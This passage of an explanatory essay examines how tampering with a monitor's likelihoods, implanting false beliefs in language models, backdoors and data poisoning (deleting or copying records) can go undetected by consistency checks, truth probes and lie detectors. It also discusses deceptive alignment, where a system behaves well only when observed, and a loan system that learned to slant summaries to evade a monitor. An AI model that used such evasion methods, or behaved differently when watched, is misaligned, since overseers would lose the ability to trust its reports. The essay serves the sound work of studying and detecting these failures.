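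He and colleagues didn't test tampering, but we can calculate how the altered monitors would score. Fitting the line requires varied priors, so suppose equal numbers of machines have correct priors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The swapped monitor's average posteriors for the three groups are 0.41, 0.50 and 0.59, which gives an M of about −0.78. That would stand out, since the language models' scores all lay between about −0.15 and 0.25. A neutralised monitor's posterior always equals its prior, so it would score exactly zero, the ideal result.

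A second reading of each machine would help here. If one machine in ten is faulty, about 9% of machines should signal twice in a row, but the neutralised monitor treats the readings as unrelated and predicts 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3%.

### Two sensors

Suppose the odds are even again and the monitor has two sensors, each with the original likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1. Their errors are independent given the state of the machine. The sensors agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. If the attacker swaps the likelihoods for only one sensor, the monitor's expected agreement rate falls to 18%, while the actual rate stays at 82%. The monitor can detect this large mismatch without knowing which machines were faulty. If the attacker swaps the likelihoods for both sensors, the expected rate returns to 82% and the mismatch disappears.

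| Readings | How often | Belief in a fault: intact | One sensor swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signal | 41% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Both silent | 41% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Sensors disagree | 18% | 0.50 | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.50 |

Swapping both sensors does more damage than swapping one and is harder to detect. When only one is swapped, the monitor has low confidence about most machines and high confidence only when its sensors disagree. Swapping both makes it confidently wrong about almost all the machines that an intact monitor would confidently get right.

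Laskey describes a measure of conflict between pieces of evidence, which she takes from earlier work by Jensen and colleagues. For two readings x₁ and x₂ it is

conflict = log₂ [ p(x₁) · p(x₂) / p(x₁, x₂) ]

The measure is positive when the readings are less probable together than they would be if they were independent. If the model is right, the average should never be positive. For the intact monitor, the average is −0.32. With one sensor swapped, it rises to 1.08 because the monitor now treats agreeing readings as conflicting. With both swapped, it is −0.32 again.

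### What unlabelled evidence can't settle

Statisticians call a model identifiable if any two different settings of its parameters give different probabilities to the observations. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) explains that models with hidden classes are not identifiable in this sense, because one can relabel the classes without changing those probabilities. The number of ways to label r classes is r!, which is two for the fault monitor and more than three million for a system with ten hypotheses. Relabelling moves each class's prior along with its likelihoods, so swapping the likelihoods alone escapes notice when the two priors are equal but not when faults are rare.

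This ambiguity does little harm in ordinary statistics, because a researcher who finds two groups in some data can name them afterwards. It can do more harm in a fault monitor, because the owner acts on the name the monitor gives each group.

Models can also make the same predictions without any relabelling. *A Parameterization-Invariant DIC* (2026) discusses several ways different parameter values can give identical likelihoods for all possible data, including reversing signs in factor analysis, a method that explains correlations by hidden factors. It also describes models with more classes than the data need, in which some end up empty or merge. The neutralised monitor resembles a model with merged classes because its two hypotheses make the same predictions.

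Having only two sensors makes the problem worse. They produce four combinations of readings, whose frequencies must sum to 1, so the data supply only three independent numbers. There are five unknowns, the fault rate and the four likelihoods. *Bayesian Inference on Mixtures of Distributions* (2008) works through such a model, with two hidden classes and two yes-or-no variables. The resulting posterior reflects the statistician's prior as much as the data.

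The general argument needs only Bayes' rule, applied to whole models instead of machines. Let M be the intact model and M′ the altered one. After evidence e,

odds of M against M′ = prior odds × p(e | M) / p(e | M′)

If M and M′ have the same predictive distribution, the last ratio is 1 for every possible e, so unlabelled readings don't change the odds, however many there are. Laskey derives a formula of this form for the odds that a model's assumptions have failed, and points out that using it requires an explicit alternative model, which few designers have. Even a designer who had the right alternative could not detect a perfect swap this way.

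Labelled outcomes can distinguish the two models. The intact table gives a probability of 0.45 to a machine that signals and turns out to be faulty, and the swapped table gives 0.05. One such machine therefore shifts the odds by a factor of nine in favour of the intact table, though how many outcomes a defender needs in practice depends on how subtle the change is. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Informative Missing Labels in Weibull Mixture Models* (2026) makes the same point about a two-class model. A wholly unlabelled sample can't determine which class is which, but labelling part of it can, if both classes can appear among the labelled cases. Knowing the fault rate also helps, but less. A swap is detectable in the monitor with a prior of 0.1 only because somebody once counted faults.

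### When answers agree

Many checks on language models test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other or with those of other models. According to *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), a single contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but for most properties it is hard to prove that a model is consistent. Even a proof of consistency would not show that the answers are true.

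Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, works out what we can learn from judges' agreement and disagreement without an answer key. Two judges who disagree can't both be perfect, but if they agree completely, we can't rule out any evaluation, including the one in which both are always wrong. The logic is also the same for every label, so it can't determine which answer should be called "faulty".

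Corrada-Emmanuel's alarms list every combination of scores compatible with the judges' totals. In one example, GPT-4 and a benchmark's creators each graded 25 pairs of model outputs. The totals alone proved that at least one judge was less than about 46% accurate on some type of verdict. This limit was loose, since GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the pairs that human experts had called ties. His companion paper, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), reports that such alarms have no false positives. They can still miss errors, for example if both judges used the same swapped table.

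Consistent error is common even without an attacker. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial exam questions, altering each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it or reordering the options. About 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent across the variants, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. The two models shared 159 of these consistent errors, compared with about 45 expected if their mistakes were independent.

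Consistency was still informative in that experiment. By the paper's counts, about 6% of consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of inconsistent ones. But that relationship holds for errors that arise on their own. An attacker can choose a consistent error, such as the swapped monitor's.

### How far linked variables help

The strongest objection is that a monitor with one or two sensors is too simple to represent a real model. A real model connects many variables, so changing one likelihood spoils predictions elsewhere. Each added sensor gives an attacker two more likelihoods to set, but it doubles the number of combinations of readings the model must predict correctly. With ten sensors and an unknown fault rate, there are 21 unknowns and 1,023 independent frequencies.

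Good evidence supports this reply. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, show that the accuracies of three or more classifiers can be estimated from their unlabelled outputs if their errors are independent given the true answer. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, use logical links between questions, such as categories that exclude each other, and report estimates within a few percent of the true accuracy on four real datasets. Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, notes that two unlabelled datasets from different populations may give better estimates than one when little is known beforehand.

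Attacks do cause the kind of side effects the objection predicts. In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) simulated an attacker who deleted or duplicated data points to push one regression coefficient from about 2 to 0. A second coefficient, which the attacker hadn't targeted, moved too. However, their attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood, and can set targets for several quantities at once. The attacker could presumably try to keep the second coefficient from moving, though this would mean changing more data.

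The objection therefore works well against partial changes but not against a complete and consistent reversal. Jaffe and colleagues recover the accuracies only up to a common sign, so the data fit equally well if every classifier is much better than chance or correspondingly worse. They resolve this by assuming that most classifiers are better than chance. That is a fair assumption about sensors built to detect faults, and an owner who made it could discover a full swap by re-estimating the monitor's likelihoods from raw readings. But the assumption comes from knowing what the sensors are for, which the readings don't reveal. If the owner instead compared the verdicts of several monitors, and the attacker had swapped the likelihoods in most of them, the assumption would be false and the method would rate the intact monitors as worse than chance.

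A complete reversal is harder to hide from people when the monitor's hypotheses are linked to ordinary events. Suppose the monitor also predicts which machines will break down within a week. If an attacker swaps only the sensor's likelihoods, the monitor will predict breakdowns after silence, when they mostly follow signals. If the attacker also reverses the link between faults and breakdowns, these predictions become correct again, but the monitor's table now shows sound machines breaking down and faulty ones continuing to run. An engineer who read that entry would notice the error at once, but the monitor's own tests would not detect it, because the monitor uses "faulty" only as the name of one of its two hypotheses.

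An attacker also doesn't need a perfect match, as long as the mismatch is too small for anyone to notice. If 45% of machines are faulty and the monitor's prior is correct, signals arrive 46% of the time, while the swapped monitor predicts 54%. Someone who counts enough readings will find the difference, but a casual check will probably miss it.

The objection is stronger for language models in one respect, because the word "faulty" is connected to so much else in their training text that reversing its meaning everywhere would make ordinary conversation go wrong. A backdoor avoids this by reversing the meaning only on inputs that contain a trigger, which the owner's tests may never include. The martingale score is also subject to the ordinary variation that can hide an attacker's change, since the unaltered models that He and colleagues tested missed the ideal score of zero in most settings.

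## How this differs from lying and concealment

A system with tampered likelihoods gives false conclusions with normal confidence, which may look just like lying to the people who rely on it. Whether it is lying depends on what the system believes and on who intends to mislead whom.

### Lying, deceiving and keeping someone in the dark

Philosophers do not agree on a single definition of lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional one, on which a person lies by telling someone else something she believes to be false, intending them to believe it. The statement can be true by accident. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner believes that his comrade is staying with cousins but tells his interrogators that the comrade is hiding in the cemetery, where he happens to be. The prisoner has still lied under this definition. Sincerely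 repeating a falsehood is not lying, because the speaker believes it.

Deception has to succeed, so a lie that nobody believes isn't deception. But deception doesn't require a false statement. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She had a date with him last night, but she answers that he has been ill for two weeks, which is true. Philosophers call this kind of misleading truth a palter.

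Concealment means withholding something true. Someone who hides a newspaper page so that a friend won't learn about a distant earthquake leaves the friend ignorant but not mistaken. Philosophers disagree about whether this is deception or only keeping a person in the dark.

The way someone causes a false belief may matter too. According to a definition James Mahon proposed in 2007, deceiving people means bringing about the evidence on which they base the false belief. Suppose Andrew wants Ben to believe that there are vampires in England. On Mahon's definition, Andrew deceives Ben if he convinces him with a book that claims to prove it, but not if he produces the same belief by operating on Ben's brain.

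This closely matches the difference between altered evidence and altered likelihoods. An attacker who inverts the fault monitor's wire acts like the book's author, and one who swaps the monitor's likelihoods acts like the surgeon. Both attackers deceive the owner, who sees a low probability on the display and believes that a faulty machine is sound. The monitor can still be sincere, in the sense that it reports the conclusion it reached. Data poisoning is harder to classify because, although forged training documents resemble Andrew's book, it is unclear whether a network adjusted to fit them believes anything on the basis of evidence.

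Research on AI deception is mostly about whether the system itself intends to mislead. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another entity in order to bring about some outcome. They cite Ward and colleagues (2023), among others. Their definition excludes mistakes and falsehoods that a model states knowingly but without meaning to deceive.

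Smith and colleagues also adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, an opossum plays dead by reflex, and a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. A tampered monitor is at most like the stick insect, because its output misleads people but nothing in the monitor aims to mislead them.

### The chain from world to report

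A report is reliable if the evidence reflects the world, the system's belief follows from the evidence, and the report expresses the belief. The failures above violate different conditions.

| Failure | Link that breaks | Does the report match the system's belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted wire | World to evidence | Yes |
| Swapped likelihoods | Evidence to belief | Yes |
| Lie by the system | Belief to report | No |
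| Concealment by the system | Belief to report | Yes, but it is incomplete |
| Rewired display | Belief to report | No |

A system whose report doesn't match its belief isn't necessarily lying. If an attacker has rewired the system's display, for example, only the attacker intends to mislead anyone.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty separately from accuracy. They ask a language model about a fact several times neutrally and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then bring up the same fact in a prompt that gives the model an incentive to say something false. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

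By these measures, a model with tampered likelihoods should usually come out as honest but inaccurate, just like a model that is merely ignorant. But the benchmark uses one prompt to measure the model's belief and another to get its statement. If a backdoor's trigger appears only in the statement prompt, the model draws a false conclusion there and a sound one in the belief prompt. The benchmark would then classify the statement as a lie, even if the model was sincere both times.

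This scenario is an inference, but the underlying problem is known. Ren and colleagues leave out prompts that claim to offer new evidence, because these might change the model's belief. Smith and colleagues found that some prompts seem to change it, so a model that contradicts its earlier answer may be honest. *Telling FIBS* (2026) therefore defines a knowing falsehood by what the model believes in the context where it makes the statement.

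### Drift, deception and information

Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, draws a similar distinction between goal drift, where a system sincerely pursues something other than what people intended, and deceptive alignment, where it hides its real goal while people are watching.

Young illustrates this with two robot gardeners whose owners want native plants in a natural style. One has come to understand beauty as symmetry, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and proudly explains why. The other knows what its owner wants but prefers grass, which takes less effort. It plants native flowers for the owner's visits and lets the grass take over afterwards.

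The formal version uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let H be the intended goal, A the system's actual goal, B its behaviour and O whether anyone is observing it (1 if so, 0 if not). Then

- goal drift: I(H; A) is far below its maximum, while B follows A whether or not anyone is watching;
- deceptive alignment: I(A; B | O = 1) ≪ I(A; B | O = 0), so behaviour reveals much less about the system's goal under observation.

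Young deals only with goals, so applying the framework to beliefs goes beyond Young's work. Let W be the true state of the world, C the system's conclusion and R its report. The natural proposal is that tampering lowers the mutual information I(W; C) while R still follows C, and that lying lowers I(C; R) when someone is checking.

This proposal fails for the monitor with swapped likelihoods. When a machine is equally likely to be faulty or not, the intact monitor's conclusions carry 0.53 bits of information about whether it is faulty. They carry the same amount after the swap, because anyone who knew about the swap could reverse every verdict. Mutual information does not depend on how the verdicts are labeled, but the owner acts on those labels. Accuracy and calibration do change after the swap.

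Mutual information is better at detecting an attacker who neutralises the sensor. If one machine in ten is faulty, the attack reduces it from 0.21 bits to zero. But like accuracy and calibration, using it requires finding out which machines were faulty.

The link from belief to report has the same weakness. A liar who always says the opposite of what she believes reveals as much information about her beliefs as an honest person does. A measure of lying therefore has to compare what the system reports with what it concluded, as Ren and colleagues do.

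Young also proposes checking whether a system's behaviour depends on being observed once its goal is known, written I(B; O | A). The equivalent check for beliefs is whether the system's report depends on being observed once its conclusion is known. It shouldn't if the system is sincere but has been tampered with. However, an owner who sees only behaviour could easily mistake a backdoor for deception. If the trigger never appears during tests, the system does well in tests and badly in use, like the gardener that plants flowers for visits.

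Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, shows how hard such cases are to tell apart. Young points out that a model may agree with a user's mistake because training has made it aim at approval, or because it knows better but stands to gain by agreeing. It might also agree sincerely, because faulty likelihoods lead it to give the user's opinion too much weight as evidence. Young accepts that nobody can yet measure a language model's goals well enough to apply the framework directly, and proposes a small simulated experiment as a start.

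### Would a lie detector notice?

Researchers have built lie detectors for language models that use a model's activations, the probabilities it gives to its answers, or its written reasoning. There is a simple argument that such detectors should stay silent on a system with tampered likelihoods:

1. Lying requires a gap between what a system believes and what it reports.
2. A tampered system reports what it believes.
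3. Lie detectors respond only to that gap.
4. Therefore lie detectors stay silent on a tampered system.

The claim that lying requires a gap holds up well. Some philosophers say that people also lie when they flatly assert something on which they have no view, but even then they are asserting something they don't believe. Others count palters as lies, even though the speaker believes what she says. The gap is then between what she believes and what she wants her listener to believe. A tampered system isn't trying to create any belief that it doesn't hold.

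The tampered fault monitor reports what it believes, because its belief is just the probability it computes. Whether a tampered language model does the same depends on what counts as a belief. Smith and colleagues argue that it is hard to say what current models believe, and that there may be no fact of the matter. If models have no beliefs, they can't lie, and a lie detector must be responding to something else.

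A model trained to say something false may or may not believe it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model might still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might have learned the response as a reflex. It is sincere only if it has come to believe the claim, so the argument about lie detectors needs evidence that training a model to say something false can make the model believe it.

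### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, provide the best evidence that it can. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false facts, one at a time, and compared three methods:

- Prompting: the prompt asserted the fact, using the best of 20 system prompts that another model wrote to be as convincing as possible.
- Mechanistic editing: a program changed the parts of the network associated with the fact.
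- Synthetic document fine-tuning: they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The facts came in four classes. Some were events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Some were conceivable but false events from before then, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to a new league in 2022. Some were subtly false technical claims, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Others were egregious falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge, for example that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

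A belief should affect more than the answer to a direct question, so Slocum and colleagues also gave the models tasks that involved the false facts indirectly. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and models trained on documents generally used the false facts in such tasks, except when the fact was egregious and the task was practical. Mechanistically edited models mostly failed to use them.

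Under pressure, the prompted models were much worse at maintaining the false claim than the models trained on documents. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it really believed. In others, the model had to find the errors in a text that contained the false claim, or defend its answer over four turns against a second model. Prompted and edited models often abandoned the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was egregiously false, and sometimes tried to persuade the second model.

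Slocum and colleagues repeated the document training on six of the facts with Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length before answering. Letting it reason for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still ended with 450°F.

The egregiously false facts are a problem for the claim that a tampered system reports what it believes. A model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so the model had no single belief for its reports to match. Li and colleagues found that untampered models state one rate of heads for a coin and predict another, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to implanted beliefs.

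Slocum and colleagues studied beliefs about facts, but one can state a likelihood as a fact. "This sensor often gives false alarms" is plausible, and a model that believed it would give a warning signal less weight. "A warning signal means that the machine is sound" is closer to an egregious falsehood. If the same pattern holds for likelihoods, an attacker could more easily make a language model discount evidence than make it reverse the evidence's meaning. A complete reversal is the easiest change to hide in a simple monitor at even odds, but it may be the hardest to make a language model believe. No experiment has tested this directly.

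### False facts that arrive in the prompt

Prompting failed in that study, but training can prepare a model for it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts. Each document came after a prompt that stated its fact inside a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted the responses that acted on the fact without mentioning its source.

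On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original model, which usually named the prompt as its source when it went along with a fact. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The new beliefs were shallower than those from training on a single fact, and the model gave them up more often when a user pushed back.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally represented the facts as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a network's middle layers into words, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. These words appeared clearly when the original model processed a false fact. In the trained model, a false fact in the tag produced no more of them than a true one. This suggests that the model did not represent the facts as false while going along with them, although these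 words are an indirect measure of disbelief.

An attacker could use this method to train a model once and later give it any false belief with a line of text. If that line cast doubt on a sensor, the model might not mention it in its explanation. Sutradhar and Roger developed the method for safety tests and didn't try such an attack.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source, and it named the source less often. They warn that training directly against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. A model might come to believe the fact more firmly, or it might only learn to stop mentioning the tag. In the second case, its answer may be sincere while its explanation conceals something.

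### What lie detectors respond to

The argument also assumes that lie detectors respond only to a difference between what a model believes and what it says. Many of them rely on truth probes, which read whether a model represents a statement as true. Such a probe can help catch a lie if it reads the model's belief correctly and the model says something else.

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. In models trained on documents, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false, except for the most egregious facts. As the argument predicts, a detector based on this probe would not flag the model for repeating the false claim.

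However, the probe gave much the same result for prompted models, which often dropped the claim when challenged. A truth probe may therefore measure what a model treats as true in the current context, whether or not the model would maintain it later. If so, the probe could miss some lies as well as tampering.

A probe trained to find implanted falsehoods did better. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, added 20 unaltered topics, and tested the probe each time on a topic it hadn't been trained on. It identified most of the false facts. With document training, it missed all the ones about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The misses on later events are weaker evidence of a changed belief, since the original model already found many of those claims plausible.

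Even when the probe could identify a falsehood, that didn't show the model disbelieved it. The synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked. A lie detector could therefore flag a tampered model because of traces left by the attacker's training. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model was lying.

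Lie detectors also miss real lies. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on models told to lie and on 13 models trained to lie. The trained models' private reasoning contained the truth, which helped confirm what they believed. Three of the detectors used activations or probabilities, and their median accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on the prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on the trained ones, where chance is 0.5. The fourth, which read the model's reasoning, scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

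These results leave a weaker version of the argument. If tampering has changed the belief that a model reports, a lie detector that works as intended should not flag the report. In practice, a detector may flag it for an unrelated reason, and the absence of a flag isn't strong evidence that the model is honest, let alone that its conclusions are right.

### A backdoor that attacks the report

Some backdoors change what a model says without changing what it believes. Smith and colleagues mention a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The model may still represent the right answer internally, in which case the backdoor has broken the link between its belief and its report.

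Whether this is lying depends on the definition. Cooney and colleagues count any false statement the model believes to be false as a lie. Ren and colleagues, like the traditional definition, also require an intention to mislead. Smith and colleagues think the model is probably producing a trained response without trying to make Alice believe anything, in which case it would not be lying under the stricter definition.

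Tasks that depend on the same belief can help distinguish concealment from tampering. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. The model still chose the feminine form of the verb when it translated "I went to the bakery" into French, so the belief was affecting its work despite the denial. If an attacker has changed the belief itself, the model's answers on related tasks should change too, as they did with the cake temperatures. This test is informative only if the trigger is also present in the related tasks.

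### A system that distorts its own evidence

A system could also avoid lying by making sure it never learns something inconvenient. Imagine a fault monitor that expects its owner to be annoyed by alarms, so it disconnects its sensor before a reading arrives. It then truthfully reports that it has no sign of a fault. The report matches its belief, so a lie detector would find nothing. The intention to mislead came earlier, when the monitor decided to disconnect the sensor, and only a check on that decision would reveal it.

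A monitor that disconnects the sensor isn't likelihood tampering as defined here, because no outside adversary is involved. If the monitor does this to keep its owner ignorant, the act is concealment, and some philosophers would call it deception. But the monitor may have no intention at all if training has just taught it a habit of disconnecting the sensor.

Smith and colleagues describe a real system with a similar ambiguity. One copy of a model summarises loan applications, and a second copy reads only the summary and decides on the loan. Training rewarded the system for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The first copy learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language. The second copy may judge each summary fairly and report its decision sincerely, even though the system as a whole has distorted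 its own evidence. Smith and colleagues suspect that this is a simple learned habit, but say further investigation is needed to rule out a deliberate plan.

### An attacker who tells only the truth

An attacker can also mislead a system that works correctly without giving it any false observations. *Deception through Half-Truths* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies an attacker who sees a set of true observations and may hide some of them. The observer applies Bayes' rule correctly to the rest, without suspecting that anyone chose what to hide. The paper proves that in some networks of variables, the attacker can make the observer's beliefs almost as wrong as possible.

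The proof uses events that are each rare, though at least one is almost certain to happen. Suppose a machine has 10,000 parts, each with a 0.1% chance of having failed, and is unsafe if any part has failed. On average ten parts fail, and the chance that none do is less than one in 20,000. Suppose ten have failed and the attacker hides the reports on them. The observer sees reports of 9,990 sound parts and assumes the other ten reports are missing by accident. The observer therefore gives each of the ten unreported parts its usual 99.9% chance of being sound, and concludes that the machine is safe with a probability of 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%.

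Choosing what to hide can be hard. Estornell and colleagues show that, in general, no efficient method can come close to the best choice unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. But an attacker can find the best choice quickly when the observations have a simple linear effect on the outcome.

Everything the observer sees is true, and the observer sincerely believes the conclusion they draw, so there is no lie to detect on either side. Ren and colleagues deliberately exclude omissions from their benchmark. By Mahon's definition, the attacker has still deceived the observer, because evidence the attacker arranged has led the observer to believe that an unsafe machine is safe.

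The observer has one false likelihood, which the attacker exploited but didn't create. The observer treats a missing report as equally probable whether or not the part has failed. An observer who knew that the attacker hides every failure, and nothing else, would infer from each missing report that the part had failed, and so would know the state of every part.

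## Attacks that have been demonstrated

In theory, hiding true records can make a correct reasoner reach almost any conclusion. Researchers have since tried such attacks on working statistical models, where they can calculate how much weight each piece of evidence gained or lost. Experiments on neural networks are harder to interpret because an attack can change a network's answer without changing how the network weighs evidence.

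### Deleting and copying true records

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, study an attacker who intercepts a dataset before the analyst sees it and can only delete true records or add copies of them. The analyst then applies Bayes' rule correctly to the altered dataset.

Each record i has a whole-number weight wᵢ, which is 0 if the attacker deletes the record, 1 if they leave it alone and 2 if they duplicate it. The analyst's posterior for an unknown quantity θ becomes

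log p(θ | altered data) = log p(θ) + Σᵢ wᵢ · log p(xᵢ | θ) + constant

Deleting a record is equivalent to setting its likelihood to 1 under every hypothesis, and duplicating one squares its likelihood. The attack therefore changes the effective likelihood of the true observations, even though the likelihood formula in the analyst's code stays the same.

Suppose an owner is estimating what share of a large fleet of machines is faulty, and initially treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally probable. Inspectors examine ten machines and find seven faulty. The posterior mean is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 0.67, and the owner will replace the fleet if it is above 0.6. If an attacker deletes three of the fault records, the owner sees four faults in seven inspections. The posterior mean drops to (4 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 0.56, and the owner keeps the machines.

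The model's stated uncertainty does little to reveal the attack. The standard deviation of the posterior rises from 0.13 to 0.16, exactly the value that a genuine sample of seven machines with four faults would produce. An owner who remembered ordering ten inspections would notice that three were missing. The attacker could keep the number of records at ten by instead deleting one fault record and duplicating one record of a sound machine. That leaves six faults in ten inspections and a posterior mean of 0.58, so these two changes are enough.

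In the general version, the attacker specifies a complete target posterior and looks for the weights that bring the analyst's posterior closest to it. To avoid detection, the attacker limits both the total number of deletions and extra copies and the number of copies of any one record, on the assumption that people are less likely to notice fewer changes. Searching every combination of whole-number weights would take too long, so most of the methods Carreau and colleagues propose allow fractional weights at first and round them at the end.

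### Four real datasets

An attacker rarely cares about the whole posterior, so Naveiro and colleagues let the attacker specify only a few quantities, such as the average of one coefficient, or only the action they want the analyst to take. To reverse a decision, the attacker only needs to change which action has the highest expected utility.

The table shows one result from each of four datasets. Carreau and colleagues attacked the first two, and Naveiro and colleagues attacked the other two. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, meaning that under the model, the true value has a 95% probability of being in the range.

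| Dataset | Records changed | Quantity attacked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in Boston | 30 of 404, deleted or copied | Effect of the number of rooms on price | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Microcredit trial in Mexico | 20 of 16,560, deleted or copied | Effect of access to credit on business profits | −4.71 | 6.28 (0.02 to 12.43) |
| Soil along the river Meuse | 20 of 152, deleted | Effect of frequent flooding on zinc levels | 0.42 (0.18 to 0.66) | 0.05 (−0.21 to 0.30) |
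| Radon in Minnesota homes | 7 of 919, deleted | Expected health cost for a home in Lake County | 2,188 | 1,976 |

The microcredit attack changed about one record in 830. Before the attack, the credible interval included zero, so the trial gave no reliable evidence that microcredit raises profits. Afterwards, the whole interval was just above zero, and a policymaker would probably have concluded that the programme works. The attack also significantly changed the model's estimate of how much profits vary between businesses, which might have made someone suspicious if they knew roughly what that figure should be. The attack on house prices was more precise, since it hardly changed the estimated effect of a house's age.

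In the soil study, the imagined attacker is a developer who wants to build on land that often floods. A regulator who found that flooding goes with higher zinc levels might restrict building there. After the deletions, the data no longer show clearly whether flooding goes with higher or lower zinc levels.

Naveiro and colleagues first tried deleting the 20 sites that most strongly support the flooding effect. This reduced the median estimate only to 0.27, and the interval stayed entirely above zero. Their own method reduced the median to 0.04, although only eight of the sites it deleted were in that top 20. Its deletions were spread along the river and included sites that rarely flood. How much a record affects the estimate depends on the other records and the rest of the model, so an auditor who looked only for missing extreme values could overlook this attack.

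The radon attack targets a regulator's decision about whether to order work on a new home whose radon level nobody has measured yet. The work costs 2,000, so the regulator should order it if the expected health cost of doing nothing is higher. Naveiro and colleagues did not let the attacker delete data on any homes in Lake County, where the new home is. But the model estimates each county's radon level partly from data on other counties, a common technique when some counties have few measurements. Deleting the data on seven homes in five other counties was enough to reverse the decision.

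Most of the change came from a lower estimate of the typical radon level in Lake County. The model's estimate of how much radon varies between homes also fell, which lowers the expected cost because very high readings become less probable. Every record from Lake County was intact, so checking local data would not have revealed the attack.

Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the original decision was fairly close. Deleting six homes from the data left the two options tied. This is good evidence that an attacker can reverse close decisions with few deletions, but clearer decisions would presumably take more.

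Like the poisoning of the spam filter, this attack corrupts the evidence while the model learns and the likelihoods afterwards. The regulator's model predicts radon in the new home from the false values it learned, and it would use the same values to interpret any later measurement there.

### Inflating a model's uncertainty

Sometimes an attacker wants to keep the analyst from reaching any conclusion. A company facing regulation, for example, might benefit if a model's estimates were too uncertain to justify action. Naveiro and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a simulated regression with 200 records, trying to widen the posterior for one coefficient without moving its average.

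With 100 deletions and copies, their better methods raised the variance from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28, while the average stayed within about 0.15 of its original value of about 2. An estimate of roughly 1.8 to 2.2 therefore became one of roughly 1 to 3. The average moved by up to one original standard deviation or slightly more, which is small compared with the new spread.

A budget of changes equal to half the number of records in the dataset is large, and Naveiro and colleagues say they chose large budgets for illustration. The result still matters for self-reports because the model's stated uncertainty is correct for the data it received, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the part of the program that reports it.

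### What the attacker knew, and whether anyone checked

Both studies assume that the attacker knows the full dataset, the prior and the likelihood. In the radon study, the attacker also knows the costs the regulator uses. These assumptions are realistic for an insider, or when an agency publishes its data and model, but much less so for an outsider.

Carreau and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knows the likelihood may not need the true prior when there is plenty of data. When they repeated the house-price attack with a different prior, it deleted and copied records similar to those in the original attack.

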